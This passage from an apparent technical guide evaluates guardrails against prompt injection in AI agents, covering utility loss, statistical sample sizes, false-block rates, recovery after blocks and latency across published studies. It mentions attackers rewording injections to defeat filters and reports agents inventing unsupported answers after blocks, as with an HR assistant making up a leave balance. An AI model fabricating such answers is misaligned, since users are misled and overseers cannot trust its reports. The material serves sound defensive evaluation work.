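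Here, s is the share of the team's tasks that are context-dependent. If one task in five is context-dependent, Progent's expected loss is 0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 40, or 10.8 points. This is only a rough guide, because AgentDyn's tasks are also longer and involve more tools. Length alone matters a lot. Li and colleagues found that undefended GPT-4o, under attack, completed every task that took two steps but only 23.6% of those that took more than ten. A sample of the team's own past tasks would give a better estimate than any weighting of two benchmarks.

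Sorting tasks by their wording isn't enough to find s. *AutoDojo* classifies 18 of AgentDyn's 60 requests as fully specified, meaning the user named the action and every detail. The agent still has to plan as it works on those tasks, because the requests don't mention the one-time code it will have to fetch.

Results on the other three models, all from AgentDojo tasks, suggest that a guardrail can reduce task completion more for a more capable agent. DeepSeek-v4-Flash completed 51 of the 57 tasks undefended and 26 with PIGuard, while GPT-4o-mini went from 38 to 25. DeepSeek-v4-Flash completed six fewer tasks with Progent and nine fewer with ROPE, drops of about 11 and 16 percentage points. Both exceed the 7-point maximum that the paper reports for these two guardrails, which is true of the three models in its main results. ROPE's figures also need some independent confirmation, since the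 researchers who reported them developed it.

How a team installs a filter can matter as much as which filter it picks. When Li and colleagues had PromptGuard 2 discard whole results, GPT-4o's utility under attack fell by almost 35 points. *AutoDojo* scored each sentence separately and removed only the ones the filter flagged. On the same tasks, GPT-4o-mini completed 37.3% under attack with the filter and 35.4% without it. The models differ, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is large.

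### Why CaMeL's utility ranges from high to zero

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) introduced CaMeL and tested it on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues summarise the result as a near-zero attack success rate with utility still high. Later tests by other researchers have been much less favourable.

| Test | Tasks | Model | No defence | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 97 from AgentDojo | GPT-4o-mini | 63.5% | 30.0% |
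| *AutoDojo* | 57 from AgentDojo | GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% |
| *AutoDojo* | 57 from AgentDojo | GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% |
| *AutoDojo* | 57 from AgentDojo | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% |
| Li and colleagues | 60 from AgentDyn | GPT-4o-mini | 46.7% | 0.0% |

These figures are compatible because CaMeL does more than fix the program in advance. A second model, which cannot call tools, extracts values from the emails and files. Before each tool call, CaMeL checks where the call's values came from against a policy. A task can therefore fail because the program is wrong, because it lacks a step that turns out to be necessary, or because the policy blocks a legitimate call.

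The missing step is enough to explain CaMeL's zero utility on AgentDyn. Every task includes a step that the program's author could not foresee, and Li and colleagues got the same result with every model they tried, so it isn't bad luck in a small sample. They attribute the failures to the fixed program. The *AutoDojo* team declined to run CaMeL on AgentDyn because it needs extensive policies written for each set of tasks, so inadequate policies may be a second cause. Better policies might reduce the number of blocked calls, but they wouldn't add the missing step to the program.

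AgentDojo has few such tasks, so most of the loss there must have other causes. Wen and colleagues blame rigid execution paths. The results for separate groups of tasks in *AutoDojo* suggest that the model and the kind of request also matter. On the 20 travel tasks, GPT-5.4-mini completed 14 with CaMeL and 14 without it, and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 11 either way. GPT-4o-mini fell from 13 without CaMeL to two with it, presumably because a weaker model more often writes a faulty program. On the 21 Slack tasks, even the two newer models completed far fewer with CaMeL. GPT-5.4-mini fell from 20 to nine, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 20 to five. Thirteen of the travel requests specify everything the agent needs to know, but none of the Slack requests do. CaMeL's policies are more likely to block an action when its details have to come from other people's messages.

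So CaMeL can halve utility or leave it unchanged, depending on the model and the tasks. Two of the three papers in the table share several authors with the third, which calls for some caution, but *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* found a similar loss on AgentDojo.

There is a good case for using a design like this on tasks it can plan. Filters and trained models make an attack less likely to work, but an attacker can keep rewording it. When *AutoDojo* generated new attacks against each defence, PIGuard's ASR with GPT-4o-mini rose from zero to 28.0%, while CaMeL's stayed at zero. Rewording can't make an attacker's text add a step to CaMeL's program. The guarantee covers only what the policies cover, though, and CaMeL's ASR reached 5.0% on the travel tasks with GPT-5.4-mini. Even so, a company whose agent only pays invoices in a known format has little reason to care about a zero on AgentDyn.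 A company with mixed work could send its predictable tasks to an agent with this design and use another guardrail for the rest, if it can tell the two kinds apart beforehand.

### How many tasks are enough

In a set of 60 tasks, each task is worth 1.7 percentage points. AgentDyn reports that prompt sandwiching raised GPT-4o's benign utility from 53.3% to 63.3%. That is a gain of only six tasks, from 32 to 38, though repeating the user's request might well help an agent stay on course.

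The ten-point gain is probably noise. If the two sets of runs were independent, the 95% interval for the change would extend from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 27. The other three models in the main results completed no more tasks with sandwiching than without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 31, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 36 to 34, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 6 to 3. Across all four models, the total rose from 105 of 240 to 106.

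Task completion can differ by a similar amount between runs of what appears to be the same setup. Undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 18 of AgentDyn's 60 tasks in Li and colleagues' runs and 22 in the *AutoDojo* runs, a difference of almost 7 percentage points. Either the model varied from run to run or some setting differed. A reader who thought one of those results came from a guarded model would have attributed the difference to the guardrail.

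Small losses need far more tasks than these benchmarks contain. For two independent sets of runs, the standard approximation for the number needed in each set is:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true completion rates without and with the guardrail. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 80% to 77% takes 7.85 × (0.160 + 0.177) / 0.0009, or about 2,900 runs in each set. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes about 290. With 60 runs in each set, a guardrail would have to cut completion from 80% to about 57% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss.

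Pairing reduces these numbers because most tasks are uninformative. An easy task succeeds with or without the guardrail, and a task beyond the model's ability fails both times. In unpaired runs, the luck of drawing easier or harder tasks adds noise to the comparison. When both versions attempt the same tasks, that noise cancels out, and only the tasks with different outcomes matter. If b is the share of tasks that the guardrail breaks and c is the share that it rescues, the number of tasks needed is roughly:

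n ≈ 7.85 × (b + c) / (b − c)²

Suppose the guardrail breaks 5% of tasks and rescues 2%. The net loss is again 3 points, but detecting it now takes about 610 tasks, each run once with the guardrail and once without, for a total of 1,220 runs instead of almost 5,900. If the agent is more erratic, so that 9% of tasks break and 6% recover, detecting the loss takes about 1,300 tasks. It's therefore worth running the undefended agent twice on the same tasks first, because the share of tasks whose outcome changes between those runs gives a rough idea of how much pairing will help.

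Bhowmik used this approach on 200 questions. With the reranker, which withholds memories it distrusts, four correct answers became wrong and six wrong answers became correct. The exact McNemar test assumes that a guardrail with no effect is as likely to break an answer as to fix one. Under that assumption, a split at least as uneven as four to six happens about three-quarters of the time, so this result is no evidence of an effect. A loss is easier to detect when few answers change, but even with only 5% changing, detecting a 3-point loss would have taken about 440 questions.

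Repeating the same tasks doesn't replace adding new ones. Ten runs of 60 tasks produce 600 results but still cover only 60 tasks. Bhowmik's majority verdicts even out the model's randomness, but the sample is still 200 questions. Treating the repeats as 600 separate questions would have made the interval too narrow.

Few teams will have hundreds of suitable tasks, and in a small test even a large loss may not be statistically significant. Teams can still decide beforehand how large a loss they would accept, say 5 percentage points, and check whether the confidence interval rules out a larger one.

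### A worked example with 32 tasks

Mayoral-Vilches also tested guards on 32 AgentDojo tasks, running each task once without an attack and twice with one. The agent was a model of about four billion parameters, small enough to run on a single workstation graphics card. Without a guard, it completed 23 of the 32 tasks when there was no attack, and attackers succeeded in 16 of 64 attempts. One guard, which used the same model in a fast mode that classifies text without generating any, reduced successful attacks from 16 to four but also reduced completed tasks from 23 to 13.

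With the guard, the agent completed ten fewer of the 32 tasks, a fall of 31 percentage points, from 72% to 41%. An unpaired comparison gives a 95% interval of about 8 to 54 points for that fall. The guard almost certainly reduces task completion, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain. An 8-point loss might be tolerable, while a 54-point loss would take away most of what the agent could do.

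Pairing the results by task gives a better test of whether there is a loss at all. The totals don't show how many tasks changed in each direction, but they limit the possibilities. If the guard broke ten tasks and rescued none, the exact McNemar test gives a probability of 0.002 for a split at least that uneven. If it broke 15 and rescued five, the probability is 0.04. The difference would miss the usual 5% threshold for significance only if the guard had rescued at least six of the nine tasks that the unguarded agent failed. A guard that works mainly by blocking is unlikely to rescue that many, so the loss is probably real.

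A second guard in the same experiment had the model write out its judgement. Attackers succeeded in 2 of 64 attempts, and the agent completed 22 of the 32 tasks, one fewer than without a guard. This guard looks much better than the first on both measures, and the nine additional tasks completed are a good reason to prefer it. But 32 tasks are too few to establish that its task loss is small. The unpaired interval around its 3-point loss extends to a loss of about 25 points, and even a guard that broke one task in ten could easily produce this result.

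## Measuring how often legitimate tool calls are blocked

Detecting a small loss in completed work takes hundreds of tasks. False blocks are easier to study because each task produces several tool calls, and a team can trace each wrongly blocked call to a particular rule or classifier and fix it. To measure false blocks, the team has to choose a unit to count, collect legitimate actions to test, and record what the agent did after each block.

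### How small error rates accumulate

Suppose a guardrail wrongly blocks a legitimate call with probability f each time it checks one. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false block in n checks is:

chance of at least one false block = 1 − (1 − f)^n

At a false-block rate of f = 0.4%, the guardrail allows 249 of every 250 legitimate calls, but over 100 legitimate calls the chance of at least one false block is 1 − 0.996^100, or 33%.

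| False-positive rate per check | 5 checks | 20 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.4% | 2.0% | 7.7% | 33.0% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 33.2% | 86.7% |

Benchmarks with short tasks make it hard to see how false blocks add up over many calls. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports only 4.22 checked calls per AgentDojo task with its guardrail, while a coding agent may make a hundred calls in an afternoon. To keep the chance of any false block in 100 checks at 5%, f, the share of legitimate calls blocked, would have to be about 0.05%, or one call in 2,000.

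Some guardrails also check each call more than once. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, the documentation for a guardrail that developers can add to their agents, describes one check before a call runs and another on the result. A hundred calls then require 200 checks, and if each check has a 0.4% chance of a false block, the chance of at least one false block rises to 55%.

Real errors aren't independent, because similar calls tend to trigger the same fault. *Parallax* (2026) reports a test of a layered guardrail on 50 legitimate actions from everyday software development, such as installing packages and sending email. In its strictest setting, the guardrail blocked 18 of them. Fourteen of those blocks came from one classifier, which had been trained to recognise the text of prompt injections but was used here to judge file writes, deletions, emails and web requests. It labelled these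 actions as injections with full confidence. This fault would probably never affect an agent that only read files, but it might repeatedly block one that wrote them.

When errors cluster like this, they affect fewer sessions than the formula predicts, but each affected session contains more errors. If the errors of Bhowmik's reranker had been independent, they would have affected 20% of questions instead of 14.9%.

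Clustering also makes retries less useful. In a test by Zheng and colleagues, the guard model ShieldAgent-THU wrongly flagged 57.7% of safe actions, but its verdicts on safe actions flipped only 8.7% of the time. An agent that repeats the same call will therefore usually get the same refusal.

It's better to measure the rates per call and per session separately than to calculate one from the other. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) describes running fixed rules that logged violations without rejecting any calls, then counting the tasks with at least one violation. The experiment was meant to show how often unguarded agents broke the rules. If reviewers also mark which logged violations were mistakes, the same log gives false blocks per call and per task. It can't show how the agent would have reacted to a refusal, though.

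### Why most alarms can be false

Even a guardrail with a low false-positive rate can raise mostly false alarms if harmful calls are rare. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) explains this problem for systems that search computer logs for signs of a break-in. In its example, a small network writes a million log records a day and has two attempted intrusions, each affecting about ten records, so only about 20 of the million records are signs of an attack. A detector that catches all 20 but also flags one harmless record in 1,000 produces about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 2% of its alarms are real. It could flag no more than about one harmless record in 100,000 if two-thirds of its alarms were to be real.

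Axelsson acknowledged that the numbers were assumptions, but the reasoning applies to any detector of rare events. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy alone and forgetting how rare the event is. For an agent guardrail, Bayes' theorem gives:

share of alarms that are real = h(1 − m) / [h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f]

Suppose one tool call in 10,000 is harmful, and a guardrail misses 17% of harmful calls and blocks 0.4% of legitimate ones, the rates Anthropic has published for auto mode's classifier. In a million calls, the guardrail would block 83 of the 100 harmful ones and about 4,000 of the 999,900 legitimate ones. Only 83 of the roughly 4,083 blocked calls, or 2%, would be harmful.

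Catching more attacks barely raises the share of alarms that are real. If the guardrail missed nothing, 2.4% of its alarms would be real. If it kept its 17% miss rate but made a tenth as many false blocks, the share would rise to 17%. Axelsson likewise concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detector, and expected a security officer who saw mostly false alarms to start ignoring every alarm.

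The guardrail in this example is still useful, since it stops 83 of the 100 harmful calls. But it blocks about 48 legitimate calls for every harmful call it stops. That may be acceptable if the agent can recover by itself, but much less so if a person has to investigate each block.

The result also depends heavily on h, which few teams know. If one call in 100 were harmful, 68% of the same guardrail's alarms would be real. Teams therefore can't apply the precision measured on a benchmark, meaning the share of alarms that are real, to a deployed agent unless attacks are equally common in both.

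### Building the set of legitimate actions

The test set should contain two groups of legitimate actions. One is a random sample of ordinary calls from the agent's own logs, which shows how often the guardrail will wrongly block users in normal use. The other is legitimate actions that look dangerous, such as deleting a folder at the user's request or paying a new supplier whom the user named. These are rare in ordinary traffic, so a random sample may contain too few to reveal that the guardrail wrongly blocks them.

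The sample of ordinary calls has to be large. In its default setting, the guardrail in *Parallax* sends the kinds of action that had confused the classifier to a different evaluator, and it blocked none of the 50 legitimate actions. But a guardrail that wrongly blocks 5.8% of legitimate calls would also block none of 50 about one time in 20, and it would have a 70% chance of blocking at least one legitimate call in a session of 20. When a test produces no false blocks, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate is roughly three divided by the number of calls tested, so showing that the rate is below 0.4% takes about 750 calls without a false block. Calls from the same session or of the same type partly repeat one another, so a sample that includes them must be larger.

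An overall false-block rate should weight the rates for routine and dangerous-looking calls by their shares of legitimate traffic. Suppose a guardrail wrongly blocks 0.1% of routine calls and 10% of dangerous-looking ones, and dangerous-looking calls make up 3% of legitimate traffic. The overall rate is 0.97 × 0.1% + 0.03 × 10%, or about 0.4%. About three-quarters of the false blocks come from that 3% of calls. A user who often deletes files or makes payments would be wrongly blocked much more often than the overall rate.

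*A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial products on deliberately ambiguous cases. All the researchers work for Beijing Caizhi Tech, whose own product, DKnownAI Guard, came first. They drew 1,018 texts from eight public datasets of attacks and harmful requests, then reviewed each by hand. They judged 852 harmful and 166 harmless in practice, although the original datasets labelled all of them harmful.

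| Product | Harmful texts blocked (of 852) | Harmless texts blocked (of 166) |
|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI Guard | 822 (96.5%) | 16 (9.6%) |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 743 (87.2%) | 17 (10.2%) |
| Lakera Guard | 812 (95.3%) | 21 (12.7%) |
| Azure Content Safety | 715 (83.9%) | 24 (14.5%) |

The top two products differ by only one case on harmless texts. The researchers also used unequal thresholds. They counted an Azure result as a block if it gave any harm category a severity above zero, but counted a Lakera result only if the product was highly confident. Some of the gap between products may therefore come from these thresholds. The researchers also decided which texts were harmless, and the winning product comes from their own company.

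The study is evidence that all four products perform poorly on ambiguous text. It can't show how often they would block ordinary work, because the test contained no ordinary requests and, according to the study, ambiguous samples produce many more false alarms than normal ones. The test also included no tool calls. A guardrail that receives only a text sample has no record of who asked for an action or whether they had permission.

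*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varies only whether an operation is permitted. Each of its 50 scenarios describes one operation, such as a refund with a fixed amount and recipient, in two contexts that authorise it and two that do not. For example, the refund is allowed while a manager's delegation is active and forbidden after the manager revokes it. A guardrail that blocks every refund or approves every refund gets half of the contexts wrong. Three security specialists labelled the contexts independently and agreed on 186 of the 200.

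The final test used 40 scenarios, which gave 80 authorised and 80 forbidden requests. Two of the eight guardrail configurations judged all 160 correctly. Qwen3Guard, which screens for harmful content, approved every authorised request but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. The wording of a refund is equally harmless with or without permission, so screening for harm gives little basis for telling the two apart.

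Success on one set of permissions didn't carry over to another. GPT-OSS Safeguard, an open model that applies a written policy, was one of the two configurations with a perfect score. Jing and colleagues then gave it 1,215 requests taken from public examples for two access-control systems, whose own software supplied the correct answers. It wrongly denied 174 of the 767 authorised requests, or 23%. In one case, it refused to let an employee view an expense claim she had submitted, because it missed the rule that gives submitters access.

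This design tests an agent guardrail better than a collection of ambiguous texts does. It takes more work, because someone has to write the permissions and settle disputes about them, but each false block shows exactly which kind of permission the guardrail failed to recognise. The four contexts in a scenario share an operation and a policy, so they aren't independent tests. Jing and colleagues kept each scenario together when calculating statistical significance.

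The same principle can help in training. Zheng and colleagues generated sets of examples that share a history up to a risky step and then diverge. In one version the agent takes the harmful action, in another it declines, and in a third it notices the risk and finishes the job safely. They also added a harmless task that uses the same tools, to keep their guard model from learning to treat payment tools or shell commands as harmful in themselves.

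In the last stage of training, they also gave more weight to whichever class, safe or unsafe, the model was judging less accurately. Compared with standard training, this reduced the false-positive rate from 24.7% to 21.6% but raised the miss rate from 11.7% to 13.6%. On AgentDojo, the guarded agent's task completion rose from 85.3% to 90.7%, while ASR rose by only 0.3 points. A false-positive rate above 20% on ordinary calls would severely disrupt the agent's work, so the examples in the first test must have been much harder to judge than the typical call in AgentDojo.

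A guardrail should also be tested at the stage of the agent loop where it will run. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compares guardrails for agents that act in physical surroundings. The content filter Llama Guard had a false-positive rate of 2.68% at the perception stage and 18.39% when it checked the agent's plan, probably because a concrete plan contains action verbs that sound riskier out of context.

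### Blocks that are not decisions

Some false blocks happen because the reviewing model doesn't return a usable decision. Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B to return its judgement with a structured explanation. In the first run, all 80 forbidden requests were blocked, but only ten of the 80 authorised ones were let through. Most of the model's responses didn't fit the required format, and the software treated unreadable responses as blocks. The model had actually denied only 22 of the forbidden requests.

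The researchers then forced the output into the correct format without changing the instructions. The model still let through no forbidden requests, and it approved 71 authorised requests, up from 10. Someone who had seen only the block counts might have tried loosening the policy instead. A log should therefore record whether each block came from a denial, an unreadable response or a timeout.

Totals can also hide changes in which requests get through. In the same run, forcing the format let through 13 authorised requests that were blocked by a simpler review asking only for a decision, but it blocked two that the simpler review allowed. One of the two was a delegated refund, and a company that depends on such refunds would notice the loss. Jing and colleagues suggest keeping a fixed list of requests that must always succeed and testing it after every change to the guardrail.

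Adding a second reviewer tends to increase false blocks, because either reviewer can stop a call. On the 1,215 access-control requests, Qwen3.5-27B made one wrong approval and ten wrong denials. Adding GPT-OSS Safeguard as a second reviewer removed the wrong approval but blocked another 171 authorised requests. The order of the reviewers did not affect which requests got through. But a second reviewer was worthwhile when the first was weak. Adding Qwen3.5-27B after Qwen3.5-9B removed 260 of 261 wrong approvals and blocked only eight more authorised requests.

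### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Many guardrails return a confidence score and block anything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate calls, so two guardrails are hard to compare if each uses its own threshold. One solution is to fix the false-positive rate, say at 1%, and set each guardrail to its lowest threshold that stays within that rate. The share of attacks caught at that threshold is the guardrail's recall, which equals one minus its miss rate.

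OpenAI has published this measure for its prompt-injection check on two datasets. The earlier version of *Prompt Injection Detection* used 1,000 synthetic agent traces, half of which contained attacks. The newer version used 537 synthetic attacks and 1,046 traces from AgentDojo, only 97 of which were harmless.

| Model doing the checking | Recall at 1% false positives, earlier data | Recall at 1% false positives, newer data |
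|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | 99.8% | 58.5% |
| gpt-5-mini | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| gpt-4.1 | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| gpt-4.1-mini (default) | 98.6% | 0.0% |

The default model's apparent drop from nearly perfect to useless is probably due mainly to the smaller number of harmless examples. With 500 of them, a 1% limit allows five false alarms. With 97, one false alarm is 1.03%, so the limit allows none. A recall of zero then means that at least one harmless trace scored as high as any attack, so a threshold low enough to catch an attack would also have flagged that trace.

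OpenAI's other figures for the newer data show how much recall can depend on one or two traces. At 95% recall, gpt-5 has a precision of 99.92%, which means exactly one false alarm, since the data contains at most 1,486 attacks. The default model's precision of 99.86% means no more than two. Allowing two false alarms would therefore raise the default model's recall from zero to at least 95%.

These precision figures are high partly because attacks make up 94% of the data, so a check that flagged every trace would have a precision of 94%. The false-positive rate is more informative but very uncertain. Two false alarms in 97 traces is 2.1%, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.3% to 7%. Across that interval, if errors are independent, a task with ten calls and two checks per call would have anywhere from a 6% to a 77% chance of a false block, which is too wide a range for a developer to decide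 whether to install the check.

Sample size may not explain the whole drop, because the synthetic traces were probably easier to classify and OpenAI changed the software between the two versions. Neither set shows how the check would behave on a developer's own agent traffic. A useful test at a 1% limit needs at least several hundred harmless examples, and a test at 0.1% needs several thousand.

### What happens after a block

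The damage from a false block depends on what the guardrail does next. A guardrail that discards a whole tool result can remove information the agent needs, as PromptGuard 2 did on AgentDyn. Ending the session loses all the work done so far. A guardrail can also refuse a single action and let the agent try something else.

If every false block ends the task, the completion rate should equal the unguarded rate multiplied by the share of tasks without a false block. The results for embodied agents fit this closely. The unguarded agent completed 61.87% of safe tasks. EMBGuard, a guardrail designed for such agents, had a false-positive rate of 26.76% when it checked plans, so the expected completion rate is 45.3%. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* reports 45.15%. When EMBGuard also received an image of the surroundings, its false-positive rate fell to 18.12%, which raises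 the expected completion rate to 50.7%. The reported rate is 50.67%.

Argus, the operating-system defence, is designed to break this link. It pauses a suspicious operation before it takes effect, kills only the process responsible and lets the agent see that its command failed. The agent keeps its context and can plan another approach. Argus ends the session only after ten such blocks, which stops an attacker from retrying indefinitely. Kashyap and colleagues chose ten because no harmless session in their pilot tests came close to that many.

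| Defence | Agent's model | Harmless runs with a false alarm (of 43) | Utility without defence | Utility with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argus | GPT-5.1 | 0 (0.0%) | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Argus | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 (4.7%) | 100.0% | 98.4% |
| Argus | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 (0.0%) | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Argus | GLM-5.2 | 12 (27.9%) | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| DataSentinel | GPT-5.1 | 9 (20.9%) | 98.4% | 100.0% |
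| CaMeL | GPT-5.1 | 2 (4.7%) | 98.4% | 77.0% |

With Argus, utility fell by an average of only 0.7 points. GLM-5.2's utility fell by 0.8 points, even though Argus raised a false alarm in more than a quarter of its harmless runs. If each of those alarms had ended the task, its utility would have fallen to about 71%. Kashyap and colleagues attribute the small loss to the agent's ability to replan. That is plausible, but the utility figures seem to come largely from runs with attacks, so the table doesn't prove that the 12 affected harmless runs recovered.

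The false-positive rate also varied widely between models, even though Argus's settings stayed the same. With GLM-5.2, false positives were concentrated in two groups of tasks where the agent had to work out for itself which addresses to contact. Argus was less able to distinguish those addresses from ones an attacker had planted. A team that changes its agent's model should therefore measure false blocks again, even if it doesn't change the guardrail.

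The two rival defences show that a false-positive rate can be a poor predictor of lost work. DataSentinel, which withholds documents that a classifier flags as malicious, raised false alarms in nine harmless runs with no loss of utility. CaMeL raised them in two, but utility fell by 21 points. When CaMeL's fixed plan lacks a necessary step, the agent never attempts it, so there is no false block to count.

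In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a guardrail can pass a call, block it, or take a middle course and tell the agent what was wrong with it. If the agent uses up its retries without fixing the problem, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and sends a person the full history. Feedback should reduce the damage from false blocks when the agent can fix a detail such as a missing value, but it can't help if the guardrail is wrong about the action itself.

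If the agent recovers from a share r of false blocks, the chance that a false block makes a session fail is roughly 1 − (1 − f(1 − r))^n. At f = 0.4% and n = 100, this chance is 33% if the agent never recovers and about 4% if it recovers nine times out of ten. Improving recovery can therefore help users as much as cutting false blocks tenfold.

However, an agent may continue after a block without having recovered. In *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening*, Shukla, Bellov and colleagues (2026) found agents giving answers that their data did not support. Their method rewrites an application's prompts and code before release to close paths that could leak data. They compared it with FIDES, which tracks where information came from while the agent runs and restricts how the agent may use it. All five applications completed every harmless task before the researchers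 added a defence.

| Application | Tasks completed, FIDES | Tasks completed, hardening | Unsupported answers, FIDES | Unsupported answers, hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email responder | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| HR assistant | 38.5% | 76.9% | 76.9% | 23.1% |
| Candidate hiring | 0% | 97.1% | 97.1% | 4.8% |
| Network monitor | 90.0% | 100% | 91.0% | 0% |
| Trip planner | 80.0% | 100% | 100% | 7.2% |

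An unsupported answer can be worse than an obvious failure. If a guardrail stops an HR assistant from reading an employee's leave balance and the assistant makes one up, the employee may book a holiday based on that number. A completion score may not reveal the problem. With FIDES, the trip planner completed 80% of its tasks even though all of its answers contained unsupported material, so the scoring must have counted some of those answers as successes.

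The size of the gap between the two methods is less reliable. Shukla and colleagues modified FIDES and ran it themselves, but its designers might have configured it differently for these applications. The HR percentages are consistent with a set of only 13 tasks. The study also reports the hardened network monitor's task completion as 91.0% in one table and 100% in another.

Hardening lowered the HR assistant's score by 23 points, and the assistant still gave unsupported answers in 23.1% of cases. Testing harmless tasks during development limited the damage. The researchers' software runs these tasks after each round of changes and sends failures back for repair. Without that step, task completion was 6 to 9 points lower in four of the five applications.

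A team testing a guardrail can look for invented answers by reading what the agent did after each false block. The agent may have found a permitted route, asked for help, admitted that it couldn't finish, or made something up. Only finding a permitted route should count as a full recovery. To identify invented answers, reviewers have to compare each answer with the data the agent received, because an invented leave balance looks just like a real one.

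## Measuring added delay and computing cost

A guardrail that never blocks a legitimate call can still make an agent slow and expensive to run. Measuring the overhead it adds to a whole task is harder than timing a single check, because the guardrail also changes how many steps the agent takes and how many tasks it finishes.

### Where a guardrail adds time

With most guardrails, the agent waits for the verdict on each check. The length of the wait depends mainly on what does the checking.

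Checking fixed rules takes almost no time. The program in *AgentWall* (2026) checks each call on a user's computer against a list of rules, such as a ban on reading private keys. Each decision took 0.2 milliseconds on average. A small classifier takes tens of milliseconds. The one in *AgentRedBench* (2026) took a median of 39 milliseconds to scan a tool result on a single processor core.

A language model takes longer, especially if it has to write an explanation. In tests for *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), Llama Guard 3 took 0.15 seconds to return only a verdict of safe or unsafe. The paper's own guard took 1.57 seconds, but it also gave a reason and, when it decided to consult the user, wrote a question for them. The agent took 3.75 seconds per step without a guard, so the slower guard lengthened each step by 42%.

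The scan in *AgentRedBench* takes 39 milliseconds, which is too short for users to notice. *AgentRedBench* argues that they don't notice it because it runs between the tool's response and the model's next step, but users are waiting for that step too, so the scan's placement doesn't hide the delay.

A guardrail can add less delay by running its check while the agent does something else. If a check takes 1.5 seconds and a mailbox search takes 2 seconds, running them at the same time adds no delay, provided the agent waits for the verdict before using the result. This works for calls that change nothing and send nothing out. A payment has to wait for the verdict because it may be irreversible. Even a web request can be risky to start early, since an attacker can hide stolen data in the address.

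AttriGuard tests each step by rerunning it with toned-down outside text. Although this test runs in parallel, He et al. measured about three times the undefended running time, presumably because the rerun can't start until the toned-down text is ready, and the verdict has to wait for the rerun to end.

Guardrails that write a plan or a policy add time before the agent's first step, and some add more throughout the task. IPIGuard, for example, first plans which tools the task needs and in what order. In tests for *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, an agent with IPIGuard made 7.51 model calls per AgentDojo task, compared with 4.25 without it, and the guardrail itself made another 1.99.

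Blocking an action also adds delay, because the agent has to revise its plan. TRIAD, the guardrail in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), sends the agent feedback to use in that revision. The average time per step rose from 1.88 to 6.98 seconds, including both the guardrail's work and the revisions. The largest overhead for a single step was 24.17 seconds. Overheads that large usually occurred when the context was long and the agent had used up all its permitted attempts.

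Timing only the checks would miss these revisions. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a verifier that compares an agent's actions with a company's policy. The paper's per-check timings run from when the agent proposes a call to when the tool's result arrives, so they leave out blocked calls, which never produce a result. Its whole-task timings include blocked calls. On simulated airline customer-service tasks, the verifier added an average of 13.0 seconds per task with GPT 5.4, 19.1 seconds with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 44.8 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

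### From one check to a whole task

Developers often report a check's speed as a median and a 95th percentile. The 95th percentile is the time within which 95% of checks finish, so it shows how long the slow cases take. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a system for production agents, instead uses a target of a 90th percentile below 100 milliseconds, a limit set as a fixed share of the application's response time. The guardrail met this target, with 90th percentiles of 57 to 61 milliseconds at loads of 5 to 50 requests a second. These timings exclude the network and the rest of the application, so users would wait somewhat longer.

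Estimating a high percentile accurately requires many measurements. *AgentWall* reports 0.745 milliseconds as both its 95th percentile and its maximum, which suggests that the test had too few calls to tell the two apart. This imprecision hardly matters when delays are under a millisecond, but it would matter for a check that takes seconds.

Slow checks, like false blocks, can affect many tasks even when they are a small share of all checks. If delays are independent, a task with 12 checks has a 46% chance of including at least one that exceeds the 95th percentile for delay.

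Percentiles can't simply be multiplied by the number of checks. Twelve times the median is usually too low, because a few slow checks pull the average above the median. Twelve times the 95th percentile is far too high, because it assumes that every check is slow. Averages do add up:

added delay per task = checks per task × average delay per check + time spent on extra planning and retries

Suppose an agent makes 12 tool calls per task and a guardrail takes 1.5 seconds to check each one, close to the median time that OpenAI reports for its default checking model. The checks add 12 × 1.5 = 18 seconds to the task. A developer might accept a 1.5-second delay but hesitate over 18 seconds. If the guardrail checks each result as well as each call, the delay doubles to 36 seconds.

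A two-stage check can be faster. A quick check looks at every call and refers only the doubtful ones to a slower, more careful check, as in Claude Code's auto mode. If the first check takes 0.4 seconds, the second takes 4 seconds, and 8.5% of calls need both, the delay for the same task is:

12 × 0.4 + 12 × 0.085 × 4 = 4.8 + 4.1 = 8.9 seconds

That is half the delay of the single check, even though the second stage is much slower. If the first stage refers more than 27.5% of calls, however, the two stages together take longer on average than one 1.5-second check. The delay also varies widely between tasks. About a third would need no second check and be delayed by only 4.8 seconds, while a task with three referrals would be delayed by 16.8. The two-stage design also reduces security, because a harmful call that passes the first stage never reaches the second.

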